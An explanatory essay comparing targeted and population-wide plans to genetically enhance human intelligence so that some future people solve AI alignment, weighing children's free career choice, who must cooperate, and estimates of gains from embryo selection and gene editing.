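# Enhancing a Whole Population or a Chosen Few: Comparing Plans for Smarter Alignment Researchers When Everyone Chooses Their Own Career

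## Two plans for making smarter people, and what free career choice asks of them

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and also the research on that problem. It differs from AI capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Some people who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity doubt that anyone alive is able enough to solve alignment. They propose to raise human intelligence, mainly by influencing the genes of future children, so that someone in a later generation can solve it. Those children may choose other work. That matters more for a plan that enhances a small chosen group, which depends on a handful of careers, than for a plan open to all parents, which needs only a small share of many able people to take an interest in alignment.

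### Why alignment might need more able people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for enhancing researchers in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that alignment has a solution, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. They compare these researchers to the alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold and were wrong every time. People could recover from the alchemists' mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to be the last. They therefore want enhanced researchers to have sound judgement about their own ideas, more than speed, so that they expect a plan to work only when it does. They place that level one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician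 John von Neumann. They don't want to hand the problem to an AI, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer, whereas humans at least start out with roughly human motives.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, worked on the same problem for seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the magazine Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve it and that probably nobody was. Writing about human intelligence amplification (HIA) as tsvibt (2025), he argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that extra brainpower should favour good outcomes, because in difficult fields they take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, for example, but only someone who understands a great deal can do it in a way that heals.

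Nobody has tested this diagnosis. No one can measure how able a person must be to solve a problem that no one has solved, so any figure for the ability threshold, the level a person is assumed to need to contribute to alignment, is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and that the race to build superintelligence must stop first.

### The yardstick and the methods

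An IQ score shows how well a person does on a set of reasoning tests compared with other people. The mean is 100, and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about 1 person in 44 scores above 130 (two SDs over the mean) and about 1 in 740 above 145 (three SDs). Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* puts six SDs at one person in a billion and seven at one in a trillion, and gives its goal as many people at seven SDs. At those rates, a world of about eight billion people would have roughly eight above six SDs and most likely none above seven. No test can measure ability that far out, so these figures are only extrapolations from the curve. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* uses IQ because it is easy to measure, but acknowledges that it falls far short of capturing a person's whole ability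 to solve problems. The essay also sets aside kindness, determination and conscientiousness as separate traits, though these surely affect what people do with their ability.

Embryo selection means choosing among a couple's IVF embryos by a genetic prediction of a trait. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a score, which the parents consider when deciding which embryo to implant. Companies already sell this, including Nucleus, which charges a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF and includes an IQ prediction. The gain is small, because the embryos of one couple differ much less from each other than strangers do. Mother Jones cites a 2019 article in the journal *Cell* that calculated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points (a sixth of an SD) from choosing among five embryos. Nucleus replies that the science has advanced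 a good deal since then, but a spokesman for a competitor, Herasight, told the magazine that an embryo's predicted IQ, in isolation, is "borderline nonsense".

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the eggs or sperm that form it. The US National Academies distinguish these edits, which descendants inherit, from somatic edits, which alter other cells of the body and affect only the patient. Raising intelligence through germline editing would mean changing many sites in the genome, most of which scientists understand poorly. Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all prohibit germline editing for reproduction, and China imprisoned the biophysicist He Jiankui after he announced the birth of edited twins in 2018. Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* reports that the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy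 and other scientific bodies have called for a ten-year moratorium. Investors have still funded start-ups that want to edit embryos. Two of these, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, say they aim only to prevent disease.

Strong enhancement is a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, or two to a little over three SDs. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes it as the step from average to genius, or from genius to world-class genius. It is 12 to 20 times the gain that the *Cell* article calculated for one round of embryo selection, and nobody can deliver it today. Even strong enhancement would leave most children well short of the most ambitious target, seven SDs above the mean, or an IQ of 205. With a gain of 50 points, a child would have to start at 155 to reach it. A plan needs separate guesses about how much ability alignment takes and how much a method adds.

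Such methods fall under reprogenetics, which Benson-Tilsen defines in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* as any technology that can affect a future child's genes.

### The two plans

A targeted plan enhances a small, chosen group and succeeds only if enough of that group do alignment work. Imagine a foundation that pays to strongly enhance 20 children. The parents share its fears about AI, and the children attend a good school where they learn about the alignment problem early. The foundation estimates that it needs five of them working on the problem by age 30. If only two do, the plan has failed, even if the others lead excellent lives as physicians, judges, violinists, or mathematicians with no interest in AI.

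A population-wide plan opens enhancement to all parents and relies on the usual share of able people choosing to work on alignment. Suppose a country with a million births a year offers enhancement to every couple through its health service, and one couple in ten accepts. Most of these couples want a healthy child, or a child who will find school easy, and hardly any have heard of alignment. Twenty-five years later, a small fraction of the ablest of these young people read about the problem and decide to work on it, as a small fraction of able people do now. The plan doesn't require anyone to identify them in advance, which nobody could have done.

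The two plans differ in who gets the enhancement and in what has to happen afterwards. Either plan could use any of the methods, although a small group could in principle get a stronger and more expensive one. Published proposals lean towards one plan or the other, and sometimes towards both on the same page.

### Free career choice

Free career choice means that no enhanced person is bound, pressured or deceived into a line of work. A contract the parents signed before the birth would bind the child, as would a debt that only alignment work could pay off. Parents who will pay for a computer science degree but not a music degree are pressuring their child. Teachers who overstate the danger of AI, or hide how little anyone knows about it, are deceiving their pupils. Honest influence is still allowed. Parents may say what they hope for, a school may teach alignment, and a laboratory may offer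 good salaries to anyone who qualifies.

Under this condition, the violinist in the foundation's group has wronged nobody. She made no promise, and other people decided to enhance her before she existed, for their own reasons. Someone who receives a benefit without asking for it is not obliged to do a particular kind of work in return. The same holds for a classmate who goes into AI capabilities research. People may argue with him, and the law may restrict his research as it would anyone else's, but he has no more obligations than an unenhanced colleague.

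Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" offers one argument for free career choice. The philosopher argued that some rights belong to the adult whom the child will become. A six-year-old cannot yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can take the choice away from her in advance by closing off the alternatives, so they hold these rights in trust until she is old enough to use them. Greater intelligence does not by itself close off alternatives, and it probably opens more careers than it closes. Feinberg's argument is therefore an objection to an upbringing that prepares a child for alignment and little else, but not to enhancement itself.

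In *The Future of Human Nature*, Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic design by comparing it with upbringing. A teenager can reject her parents' ambitions because they put them to her in words, but she cannot argue with a genome that someone else chose for a purpose. Habermas feared that she would find it harder to see herself as the sole author of her life and the equal of the people who designed her. This objection applies to both plans, since in both someone else selects the genes, but it is stronger against the targeted one. Parents who want a bright child leave open what she will do with her intelligence, while the foundation's 20 children will learn sooner or later that they were meant to become alignment researchers.

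Benson-Tilsen, who is part of the enhancement movement, has a similar worry. His *Downside risks of genomic selection* (tsvibt, 2022) lists objectification among the intuitions against choosing children's genomes and adds that such intuitions almost always have a real basis. His later essay on eugenics discusses the authoritarian eugenics of the last century, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "coercive state programs designed to promote social goods". He traces part of the harm to the habit of treating reproduction as a means to collective goals and valuing children by what they contribute to the state. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he wants parents to choose by what the future child would want. He also hopes that some of the smarter people produced by reprogenetics will solve alignment. These two positions are consistent only if he places that hope in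 the whole generation and never in a particular child.

None of this requires believing that enhancement is wrong. Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, questions the argument from human dignity that international bioethics bodies apply to parents' genetic choices, and Benson-Tilsen, in *The principle of genomic liberty*, argues that parents have a broad right to make such choices. A reader can accept both positions and still support free career choice, because it protects the child's liberty to decide what she does with her life, not the parents' liberty to make choices about her genome.

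### The reply from hope and from the stakes

Free career choice allows parents to have hopes for their children. As defenders of a more directed plan can point out, parents have always paid for tutors, moved to another country for a better school and talked about the family firm over dinner, and few people call this treating a child as an instrument. A hope becomes pressure when the child suffers for not fulfilling it. A targeted plan fails if too many of the children choose other careers, which gives everyone around them a reason to make the consequences of doing so worse.

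The appeal to the stakes is harder to dismiss. If the alternative is that everybody dies, putting some pressure on a few gifted teenagers seems a minor harm. The If Anyone Builds It page grants that a "crack team" of engineered geniuses raises ethical issues, but says these have to be weighed against letting superintelligence kill everyone. States conscript adults in smaller emergencies, but an officer can see whether a conscript has dug a trench. Alignment, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, calls for people who catch their own rationalisations, and it is hard to see how anyone could force that from a violinist who would rather be elsewhere. The foundation would also have to commit a child to the work two or three decades before anyone knew whether the emergency still existed or whether she had any gift for the problem. Someone who was certain that a single person's work stood between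 humanity and extinction might still override free career choice, and Feinberg and Habermas would probably not dissuade him, but no planner has that certainty about an embryo.

Even readers who are not persuaded by the moral case for free career choice have a practical reason to keep it as a condition. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, partly because that makes its benefits harder to defend, so a plan that passes this stricter test has better evidence behind it. Requiring free career choice also makes the test stricter. A plan that still produces alignment researchers when everyone may choose other work does not depend on a power over other people's lives that its planners may never have and should not want.

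### From births to researchers

Under free career choice, a plan's prospects come down to a chain of questions, each of which takes up the answer to the one before:

1. How many births does the plan cover?
2. In what share of those births do the parents use the enhancement? This share is the uptake. In a targeted plan the first two answers shrink to the size of the chosen group.
3. How many of the enhanced children pass the ability threshold who would otherwise have fallen short of it?
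4. What fraction of the people above the threshold choose alignment work and stay in it? This is the career share.
5. How many additional able people, on average, does the plan therefore put to work on alignment? This is the yield.

The yield excludes anyone who would have been able enough, and would have done the work, without the plan. It is also an average, which can hide a lot of risk. Twenty children who share a school, friends and worried parents may well make correlated choices, meaning choices that tend to go the same way because of what the children share. Such a group can have a respectable average yield and still, in a bad decade, send nobody into alignment.

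## Find out whose cooperation the plan needs

Every link in that chain depends on someone's decision. A government may forbid the enhancement, a couple may not want it, and the child may grow up to choose music over alignment research. Before assigning numbers to the links, it helps to list who has to agree for the proposal to work, when they have to agree, and whether anyone else could take their place.

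### How to read a proposal

Proposals for enhancement rarely list the people whose cooperation they need. Their usual claim, that enhanced humans could solve alignment, omits the step in which a person decides to accept a job. The remedy is to rewrite each step as a decision that someone makes. For the foundation with its 20 children, the steps become: a donor pays, a laboratory agrees to do the work in a country whose government allows it, 20 couples agree to take part, and some two decades later at least five of the children decide to study alignment and are still working on it at 30.

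The next step is to consider what happens if each party refuses. If a donor, laboratory or couple drops out, the foundation can look for another, and if one government forbids the work, it can try a second. But if 16 of the 20 children choose other careers, the foundation has nobody else to ask. It would have to begin again with new embryos and wait another two or three decades.

For the country that offers enhancement through its health service, the same exercise shows that the plan depends much more on the legislature than on any single couple or child, because one vote can end the programme for everybody. So a population-wide plan also depends on particular people, but they sit in parliaments and ministries. Any refusal usually comes at the start, when the planners have spent little and can try again after the next election, whereas the foundation learns only at the end whether its children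 will cooperate.

Any plan would fail if people refused to halt the race to superintelligence. On their If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who dislike enhancement to help stop the race anyway. Both targeted and population-wide plans also need biologists willing to do the research, and governments and companies willing to use a solution once somebody has found it. These are serious obstacles, but because both kinds of plan face them, they don't help anyone choose between the two. Agreement that only one plan needs is more useful for that choice.

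### The crack team

In the online If Anyone Builds It supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would help the world through the arrival of superintelligence. They worry that such a group might pursue its own interests or grab power, but call this manageable if the members "start out visibly altruistic and charitable", if their intelligence rises only slowly, and if they work in an institution with a well-designed structure and incentives.

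This appears to be a targeted plan, since it needs the members of the team to do the work. The conditions guard against people who take the job and abuse it, but none of them ensures that the members will choose the job. An altruistic genius may sincerely conclude that she can do more good in malaria research. Since she is free to choose her career, the institution can do little more than offer her a good salary and good colleagues.

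Somebody also has to pick the members. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, the If Anyone Builds It companion page for scientists and funders, says people "seem to have a chance" of telling who is actually kind from who is somewhat sociopathic. That is a modest basis for choosing members, particularly when the candidates know that kindness will get them in.

The proposal doesn't make clear whether the members are adults or people engineered before birth, and this changes who has to agree. Taken literally, the condition that members be visibly altruistic calls for adults with a record of decent conduct, who would consent both to the enhancement and to the job. Their intelligence could then rise in stages while colleagues watched for changes in character. But "genetically engineered" suggests children, and the companion page lists research on both routes. If the enhancement happens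 before birth, the planner can only guess at the children's future altruism from their parents or their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares may also mean that many children would be enhanced and the institution would later recruit the kind ones from among those who applied, which would be a population-wide plan with selective hiring.

The size of the team is also unclear. A crack team sounds like a dozen people, or perhaps a hundred, but later on the same If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares write about "a large number of upgraded researchers". If some of the enhanced people decline to join, the plan would have to enhance more people than it needs as researchers.

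The companion page widens the proposal again, suggesting that smarter people who fail to solve alignment might still lower the risk by designing better treaties and professional rules, or by speeding up medicine so much that fewer people see a need for superhuman AI. On that view, a diplomat or a cancer researcher is still part of the plan.

Anyone who argues for or against the crack team should therefore say which version they mean. Adults of proven character fit the stated conditions best, but methods for enhancing adults are further from working than those for embryos. It would be unfair to read the wording too strictly, because Yudkowsky and Soares describe enhancement as one option among several and say it is very uncertain whether such a plan would work.

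### Open access

Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, which rules out choosing the recipients. He assumes this partly because he wants a stricter test and partly because a restricted scheme would be hard to carry out. The people excluded would object, with good cause, so in many situations the planners could not be very selective.

His ethical reason is a strong presumption in favour of sharing a method that works. He accepts exceptions: an inventor need not share a method at once, and access to reprogenetics may become equal only after an expensive early stage of development. But he thinks the presumption is especially strong for reprogenetics, because parents already use it to lower their children's risk of disease. A clinic that could also raise a child's IQ with the same equipment could hardly turn away a family because the parents had no interest in AI.

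Safety is another reason. Writing as tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen warns that if only a small group has a powerful technology, people with bad intentions may capture it and escape society's control, or the group itself may start to behave badly. If everyone has it, the majority also becomes better at keeping such people in check. He says this benefit depends on wide availability, but it also requires the majority to use the technology. If the law allows everyone to use it but only enthusiasts do, a small group still ends up ahead.

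Benson-Tilsen asks almost nothing of the enhanced children. He posted *New cause area* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. A critic there doubted that enhanced children would use their talents to reduce existential risk, and asked what percentage of the world's smartest people focuses on it now. Benson-Tilsen replied that the children "can and should do what they want", and asked whether the critic thought the result would be bad on balance.

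In the same discussion he describes a "motivational firewall". His motive for working on reprogenetics is to reduce the danger from AI, while his aims within it are to let parents give their children healthy and capable lives, with safeguards against misuse. He wants to state both openly and keep them apart, so that a supposed benefit to humanity never becomes a reason to push people into reproductive choices. If he succeeds in keeping them apart, a whole generation could ignore alignment without anyone having broken a promise. The parents would have got what the clinic offered them, and only Benson-Tilsen's own hope would have failed. He is also unsure that the benefit would come through alignment. He has become pessimistic about solving it, and thinks some of the kids might find another way to make the world safe.

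His earlier writing is more ambiguous. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he urges readers to create humans who can navigate the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and calls this the only way forward for humanity. That can sound as if he is choosing a career for people who do not exist yet. The passage is compatible with open access, since he wants many such people and does not assign the work to any of them, but an enhanced teenager who read it might well feel it was about her.

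The people who can stop an open-access plan are mostly lawmakers and voters. Benson-Tilsen estimates in *New cause area* that public opinion splits roughly 45 to 55 on using these methods to prevent disease, and 30 to 70 on using them to raise intelligence. One commenter warned that asking for everything at once, including choices about personality and looks, could lead the public to reject all of it, and pointed to the lasting hostility towards genetically modified food. Benson-Tilsen prefers to discuss all the traits now for the sake of honesty, but he concedes that the commenter may be right about how to introduce them.

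A plan described as open to everyone can still be selective. The commenter imagined a charity that pays for cognitive enhancement if the recipient accepts a voluntary moral upgrade, such as greater empathy, and admitted that this raises hard questions about who defines moral improvement. Only parents who could afford the enhancement themselves could get it without accepting the condition, so it helps to check both the price of an open-access scheme and its conditions. The critic in the same discussion expected the customers to be a tiny group of rich people determined to have clever children. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would be true at the very beginning, but he expects the price to fall, quite possibly below that of IVF today.

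### A few thousand children of enthusiasts

In the online discussion *People who want genius superbabies*, one commenter compares two futures. In one, enhancement becomes so popular that the whole world gains ten IQ points per generation. In the other, which the commenter finds more realistic, it starts with a few thousand children of "rationalist-type people who really care about intelligence". The rationalist community is a loose movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. Its members prize clear reasoning, and many fear advanced AI.

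Nobody assigns these children any work. The commenter wonders what they would do, and suggests that they might grow up very smart and very weird, and be too few to shape society to their tastes. But many people see such children as the best hope of saving the world, and the commenter doubts they could make the critical difference to alignment without gaining much influence over society's values.

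A handful of mathematicians can solve a problem without holding elected office. But they would need influence, or influential friends, to get governments and companies to act on the answer.

The scenario is hard to classify. Parents volunteer, as in a population-wide plan, but the children form a small group from similar homes, like the foundation's 20 but at least a hundred times larger. Which kind of plan it is depends on whether the supporters are counting on these particular children. If a clinic opens to everyone and rationalists happen to arrive first, the plan can still work even if all their children become violinists, because the next decade's children will come from other homes. But if the supporters expect superintelligence soon after this first generation grows up, these few thousand are the only ones who can help. The plan is then targeted, however open the clinic, and parents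 who believe this will find it hard to be relaxed about their children choosing other careers. The commenter doesn't say which case is meant.

The exchange also shows whose agreement planners would need to stop, which is easy to forget. Another participant had argued that society could reverse the enhancement if a generation of enhanced children turned out badly, because the children of exceptional people tend to be closer to the average, so most of the effect would disappear in one generation. (That is doubtful when both parents are enhanced, since they would pass on most of their selected genes.) The commenter replied that enhanced people would want children like themselves and would refuse to go back. If everyone had been enhanced, that refusal would settle the matter. A few thousand enhanced people could continue with their own children, but they couldn't make everyone else do the same.

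### Enhancing people who already do the work

The child's career choice is a difficulty because the child is enhanced before making it. An obvious alternative is to enhance people who have already chosen. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (GeneSmith and kman, 2023) describes a plan to make alignment researchers smarter and "then kindly ask those researchers to solve alignment". GeneSmith and kman estimated that everyone's life then depended on a few hundred engineers and mathematicians, all of whom had chosen the field before anyone proposed to enhance them.

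This avoids the worry that someone designed a child for a purpose. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists the baby's inability to consent as a drawback of germline engineering that the adult methods avoid. A commenter on *New cause area* asked for parallel work on adult methods for this reason. Benson-Tilsen agreed enthusiastically, but added that all the routes were speculative and hard to speed up, and that some were potentially quite dangerous.

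The researchers still have to agree to an unproven procedure on a healthy brain, and then to stay in the field. A researcher who becomes much more capable might see that her old approach was hopeless and leave, or an AI company might make her a better offer. Under free career choice, she can go. She should also be free to refuse the procedure, and that freedom needs protecting because a laboratory whose best people have all had the treatment could easily make life uncomfortable for a colleague who refuses. Refusals do less damage here than in any plan that starts with embryos, because the planners hear about them within weeks and a researcher who declines the treatment can still work on alignment.

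The weak point of GeneSmith and kman's plan to edit genes in living brains is the biology. They estimate that at least 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points on average. A doctor would inject tiny bubbles of fat, similar to those in some Covid vaccines, into a vein. The bubbles would have to get past the liver, cross from the blood into the brain, enter its cells and deliver the instructions for a protein that rewrites chosen variants.

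*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* also roughly estimates how much less an adult would benefit than an embryo. About half of the edits would succeed in an average brain cell. Each variant would have about half its usual effect, because some of the relevant genes act mainly while the brain is developing. After smaller deductions for accidental damage and for sites that the editors cannot reach or safely change, an adult would get about a fifth of the benefit that an embryo would get from the same edits. With the genetic data available in 2023, an embryo would gain at most about 30 points, so an adult would gain at most about six.

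GeneSmith and kman calculated that better data, in the form of test scores and DNA from three million people, could plausibly raise the gain for an adult above 100 IQ points. But their model simply adds up the effects of separate variants. It also predicts that someone could assemble a human genome with an IQ of about 900, which they don't believe. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen puts the ceiling at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points, and calls that optimistic.

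Adult methods remained speculative in 2026. Benson-Tilsen reviewed them in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026) as an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund planned to give two to four million dollars that year to work on human self-enhancement. He was still asking for a good way to get gene editors into the brain, and he doubted that editing could do much once the brain had developed. Neuralink seemed to him to be making commercial progress with brain implants, but he knew of no path to the far larger number of connections he thought necessary, and it was unclear to him how implants would make anyone much more intelligent. He was interested in returning adult brain cells to a more childlike state, in which people learn faster, but feared that this would damage the existing mind and cause mental illness. In 2024 he had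 dismissed drugs and brain training as too weak to matter. When a reader asked about the time available, he replied that something faster than reprogenetics would be nice, but he saw no way that seemed likely to work.

Benson-Tilsen has a stake in reprogenetics, so his low opinion of its rivals should carry somewhat less weight. But he was looking for adult projects to recommend for funding, so he had good reason to name a promising one. The reading list on the companion page from If Anyone Builds It also has only two entries on adults, compared with seven on germline engineering. One of the two is GeneSmith and kman's analysis, and the other is Benson-Tilsen's own speculations about brain-computer interfaces.

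Part of the difference comes from the available evidence. Geneticists can compare many living people who have carried different variants since conception and see how they turned out. No such record exists for a variant that reaches a brain at the age of 35, or for a drug that loosens the connections between its cells. Strong enhancement of embryos is also unproven, but its supporters at least have data on the genes they want to choose. Someone who prefers the adult option accepts greater doubt about whether the method works in return for less doubt about what people will choose.

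In the table, the crack team appears twice because its two main readings need agreement from different people.

| Plan | Who gets the enhancement | Who must cooperate | What happens if they decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack team of adults | Adults with a record of altruism | The adults, who must accept both the procedure and the job, and an institution to choose and employ them | The institution asks other adults; the plan fails if too few suitable people accept |
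| Crack team engineered before birth | A small number of chosen embryos | The parents and, about two decades later, enough of the grown children | Other parents can replace those who refuse; nobody can replace the children without starting again |
| Open access | Children of any parents who want it | Lawmakers, clinics and many parents, then a small share of the grown children | Lawmakers can stop the plan in their country; a refusal by one couple or one child changes little |
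| A few thousand children of rationalists | Children of the first enthusiasts | A few thousand couples and a clinic, then an unstated number of the children | Later children may do the work if access widens; if supporters count on this generation alone, the plan fails |
| Existing alignment researchers | Adult volunteers already in the field | The researchers, who must accept the procedure and stay in alignment | Those who refuse the procedure carry on as before; those who leave the field take the enhancement with them |

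## Count how many people reach the needed ability

Suppose everyone who has to act before the children are born agrees to do so. The planners then need to know how many of the children will be able enough to work on alignment, whatever careers they later choose. This number is very sensitive to the ability threshold, how many IQ points the method adds and how many parents use it. Raising the threshold by 15 points, for example, can cut the number to a twentieth or less, so a total explains very little without the assumptions behind it.

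### A few exceptional minds or many very able ones

Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers a step or two beyond von Neumann, and Benson-Tilsen's most ambitious target is seven standard deviations above the mean. Both goals reflect a belief that peak ability matters far more than the number of researchers. Somebody has to understand how to steer a superintelligence, and a thousand people who nearly understand it can't replace one who does. Extra people help most when they can divide the work into parts and test each part separately.

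In 2013, *New Paper*, from Benson-Tilsen's former employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the work of building a general AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making one safe. MIRI was therefore unsure whether a smarter humanity would make safe AI any more likely.

Other people expect the number of capable researchers to matter more than peak ability. Much of the work in any research field consists of designing experiments, writing software and finding mistakes in colleagues' arguments, and many people without von Neumann's ability do these things well. A larger field can also try more approaches, which helps when nobody knows which will succeed. And a more capable population might govern itself better, agree to slow the race to superintelligence and so give the researchers more time. Those who care most about peak ability answer that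 any plan involving children already assumes a wait of two or three decades, and that enhancement would take decades more to spread widely enough to improve governments.

Much of this dispute depends on whether people can recognise a correct solution. If a solution is hard to find but easy to check, each additional able person is another chance of success, and the rest of the field can adopt what she finds. If nobody can tell a real solution from a plausible mistake, each additional person may also add to the mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the second situation, but nobody has tested that.

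The two answers favour different plans. If an IQ of 145 is enough, a small gain across many births will lift many people over the threshold, because many unenhanced people fall just short of it. If alignment takes an IQ of 190, hardly anyone is close enough for a small gain to suffice, so a plan needs a method that raises IQ by a large amount. The count below uses 145 as a convenient starting point, and higher thresholds give very different results.

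Using a threshold on IQ alone also overstates how many capable researchers either plan would produce. Gignac, in a 2025 paper listed on Gwern's *‘high IQ’ tag* page, estimates that fewer than 85 people in a million are exceptional across several key traits, compared with about 1,350 in a million who have an IQ above 145. If alignment also takes rare persistence or calm, a method that raises only IQ will produce many people who meet the threshold but still can't do the work.

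### What one round of embryo selection gives

The average gain from choosing the best embryo depends on how far the top of a small group usually is above the group's average, how much the embryos actually differ in the trait, and how accurately the predictor ranks them. For the first of these, the best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 SDs above the mean.

Later writers start from the estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports that Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples and assumed that the IQs of one couple's children have a standard deviation (SD) of 7.5 points. Picking the best of ten embryos then gains 1.54 SDs, or about 11.5 points, over picking one at random. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. On the same assumptions,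 picking the best of two gains about 4 points, and picking the best of a hundred gains about 19.

Those figures assume a predictor that ranks embryos perfectly. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Gwern, 2016) uses more realistic predictors. Common genetic variants explain at least a third of the differences in people's intelligence scores, so a predictor based on them could gain at most about 9 points when parents choose the best of ten embryos. The best predictor available in 2016 would have gained about 3. Some eggs never become healthy embryos, some embryos die during freezing or fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry, so the child who is born is often not from the embryo ranked first. Accounting for these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients reduced the expected gain to 0.39 and 0.68 points.

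Karavani, Zuk and colleagues noted that both of these earlier analyses used only mathematical modelling. Their own article, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), is the source of the average gain of about 2.5 points that Mother Jones cited. They found that improving the predictor raises the gain faster than adding embryos does, and that the result for any one child is very uncertain. They also studied large real families, in which the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

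A sceptical blog post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the maximum gain from selecting among ten embryos at about 6 IQ points, which is less than the average difference of about 8 points between a person's scores when they take an IQ test twice. This is a strong objection for a couple deciding whether to pay, since they will never be able to tell whether the selection worked. It has less force for a planner counting people across a whole country, because a small average gain remains after test errors cancel out over hundreds of thousands of children.

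Predictors have improved since 2019, though by how much is disputed. Researchers build them by comparing the DNA and test scores of strangers, but strangers with similar genes often have similar schools, neighbourhoods and incomes too. Martschenko and Trejo, in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, warn that part of what looks like a genetic effect is due to this shared background. That part can't help anyone choose between embryos that will grow up in the same home. Testing a predictor on siblings corrects for this, and when Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) did so, they found that the predictor lost a good deal of its power.

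In 2026 the company behind a commercial predictor reported a smaller loss of accuracy within families. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings in a British research database, the strength of the prediction fell from 0.41 among strangers to 0.36 within families, on a scale where 1 would be perfect. The volunteers had taken a test of only 13 questions. After correcting for the test's unreliability, the company put the within-family figure at about 0.46. If the true figure is about 0.45, choosing the best of five embryos would add 5.5 points and the best of ten a little over 7, before any losses in the clinic. But the company has kept its method secret, so nobody outside it can check the claimed accuracy. The predictor was also about a third weaker among African American children, and about two-fifths weaker among a small sample of East Asian American children, than among children of European descent.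 A population-wide plan has to serve all these families, so its average gain would be smaller than these estimates.

Five points is therefore an optimistic estimate for one round of selection in 2026, and Gwern doubts that such selection will ever add more than about half an SD, or 7.5 points.

### What strong enhancement would need

The obvious way past that limit is to choose among many more embryos. A typical IVF patient ends up with about five, and doctors cannot safely stimulate the ovaries to release many more eggs. Gwern describes two other ways to get eggs: ripening immature ones from the ovary in a laboratory, or turning skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. Either could give a couple hundred embryos. Gwern expects a gain of one to two SDs in practice, because each additional embryo costs money to test and adds less than the last.

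Iterated embryo selection would go further by breeding several generations in the laboratory. In the steps the blog post quotes from Shulman and Bostrom, technicians pick the embryos with the best scores, extract their stem cells, mature these into sperm and eggs in six months or less, cross them to make new embryos, and repeat until the changes add up. Statistically, the result isn't limited to the range of embryos one couple could produce. MIRI thought this might be the only method, apart from copying brains into computers, with a large enough effect to change the odds of safe AI much.

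The biology doesn't work yet. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. The entry reports that the typical forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from these cells in the 2030s. That birth would be only the first step, because iterated selection requires repeating the whole cycle reliably several times.

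Editing an embryo's DNA requires knowing which variants cause a difference and which merely sit near the cause, while embryo selection does not. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* reports that researchers at Columbia University have edited early human embryos with much less chromosome damage than earlier attempts caused, but their technique is not ready for use in reproduction. Gwern estimates that writing a whole genome from scratch would cost about $1 billion. Unlike these methods, cloning an exceptionally able person needs no predictor, and it could yield a child three to four SDs above the mean. But it is illegal in many countries, and Gwern expects hardly anyone to use it.

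Strong enhancement might be affordable for a whole population despite its high upfront cost. Gwern guesses that iterated selection would cost between $1 million and $100 million, which a foundation might pay but a health service could not pay for every couple. However, Shulman and Bostrom point out that most of this cost is fixed, so the provider could spread it over many children. Those children would be less closely related to the parents who raise them and more closely related to one another. Most couples want a child of their own, so few might choose the method even if it were cheap per child.

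### How many parents would use it

Embryo selection requires IVF, which most couples don't use. The unsigned essay *Embryo Genetic Selection* puts IVF at one birth in 36, or just under 3%, though this figure is rough. Even if all of those couples chose an embryo by its predicted IQ, uptake would be far below 10%. Reaching 10% would require many couples who can conceive without IVF to choose hormone injections and an operation to collect eggs.

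Price is another obstacle. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) put an IVF cycle in the United States at tens of thousands of dollars, plus thousands more for testing the embryos. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income Americans, doesn't cover it.

Martschenko and Trejo report that the United States has no rules on choosing embryos by such scores, while the United Kingdom, Germany and France ban it but leave loopholes. A health service in any of those three countries could not offer selection until the law changed. *Embryo Genetic Selection* argues that bans mainly keep out the middle class, because rich patients can travel. If so, a ban would leave the population-wide plan with a small and unusual set of parents. Doctors may limit uptake even where selection is legal. According to Noema, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that this kind of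 screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it for now.

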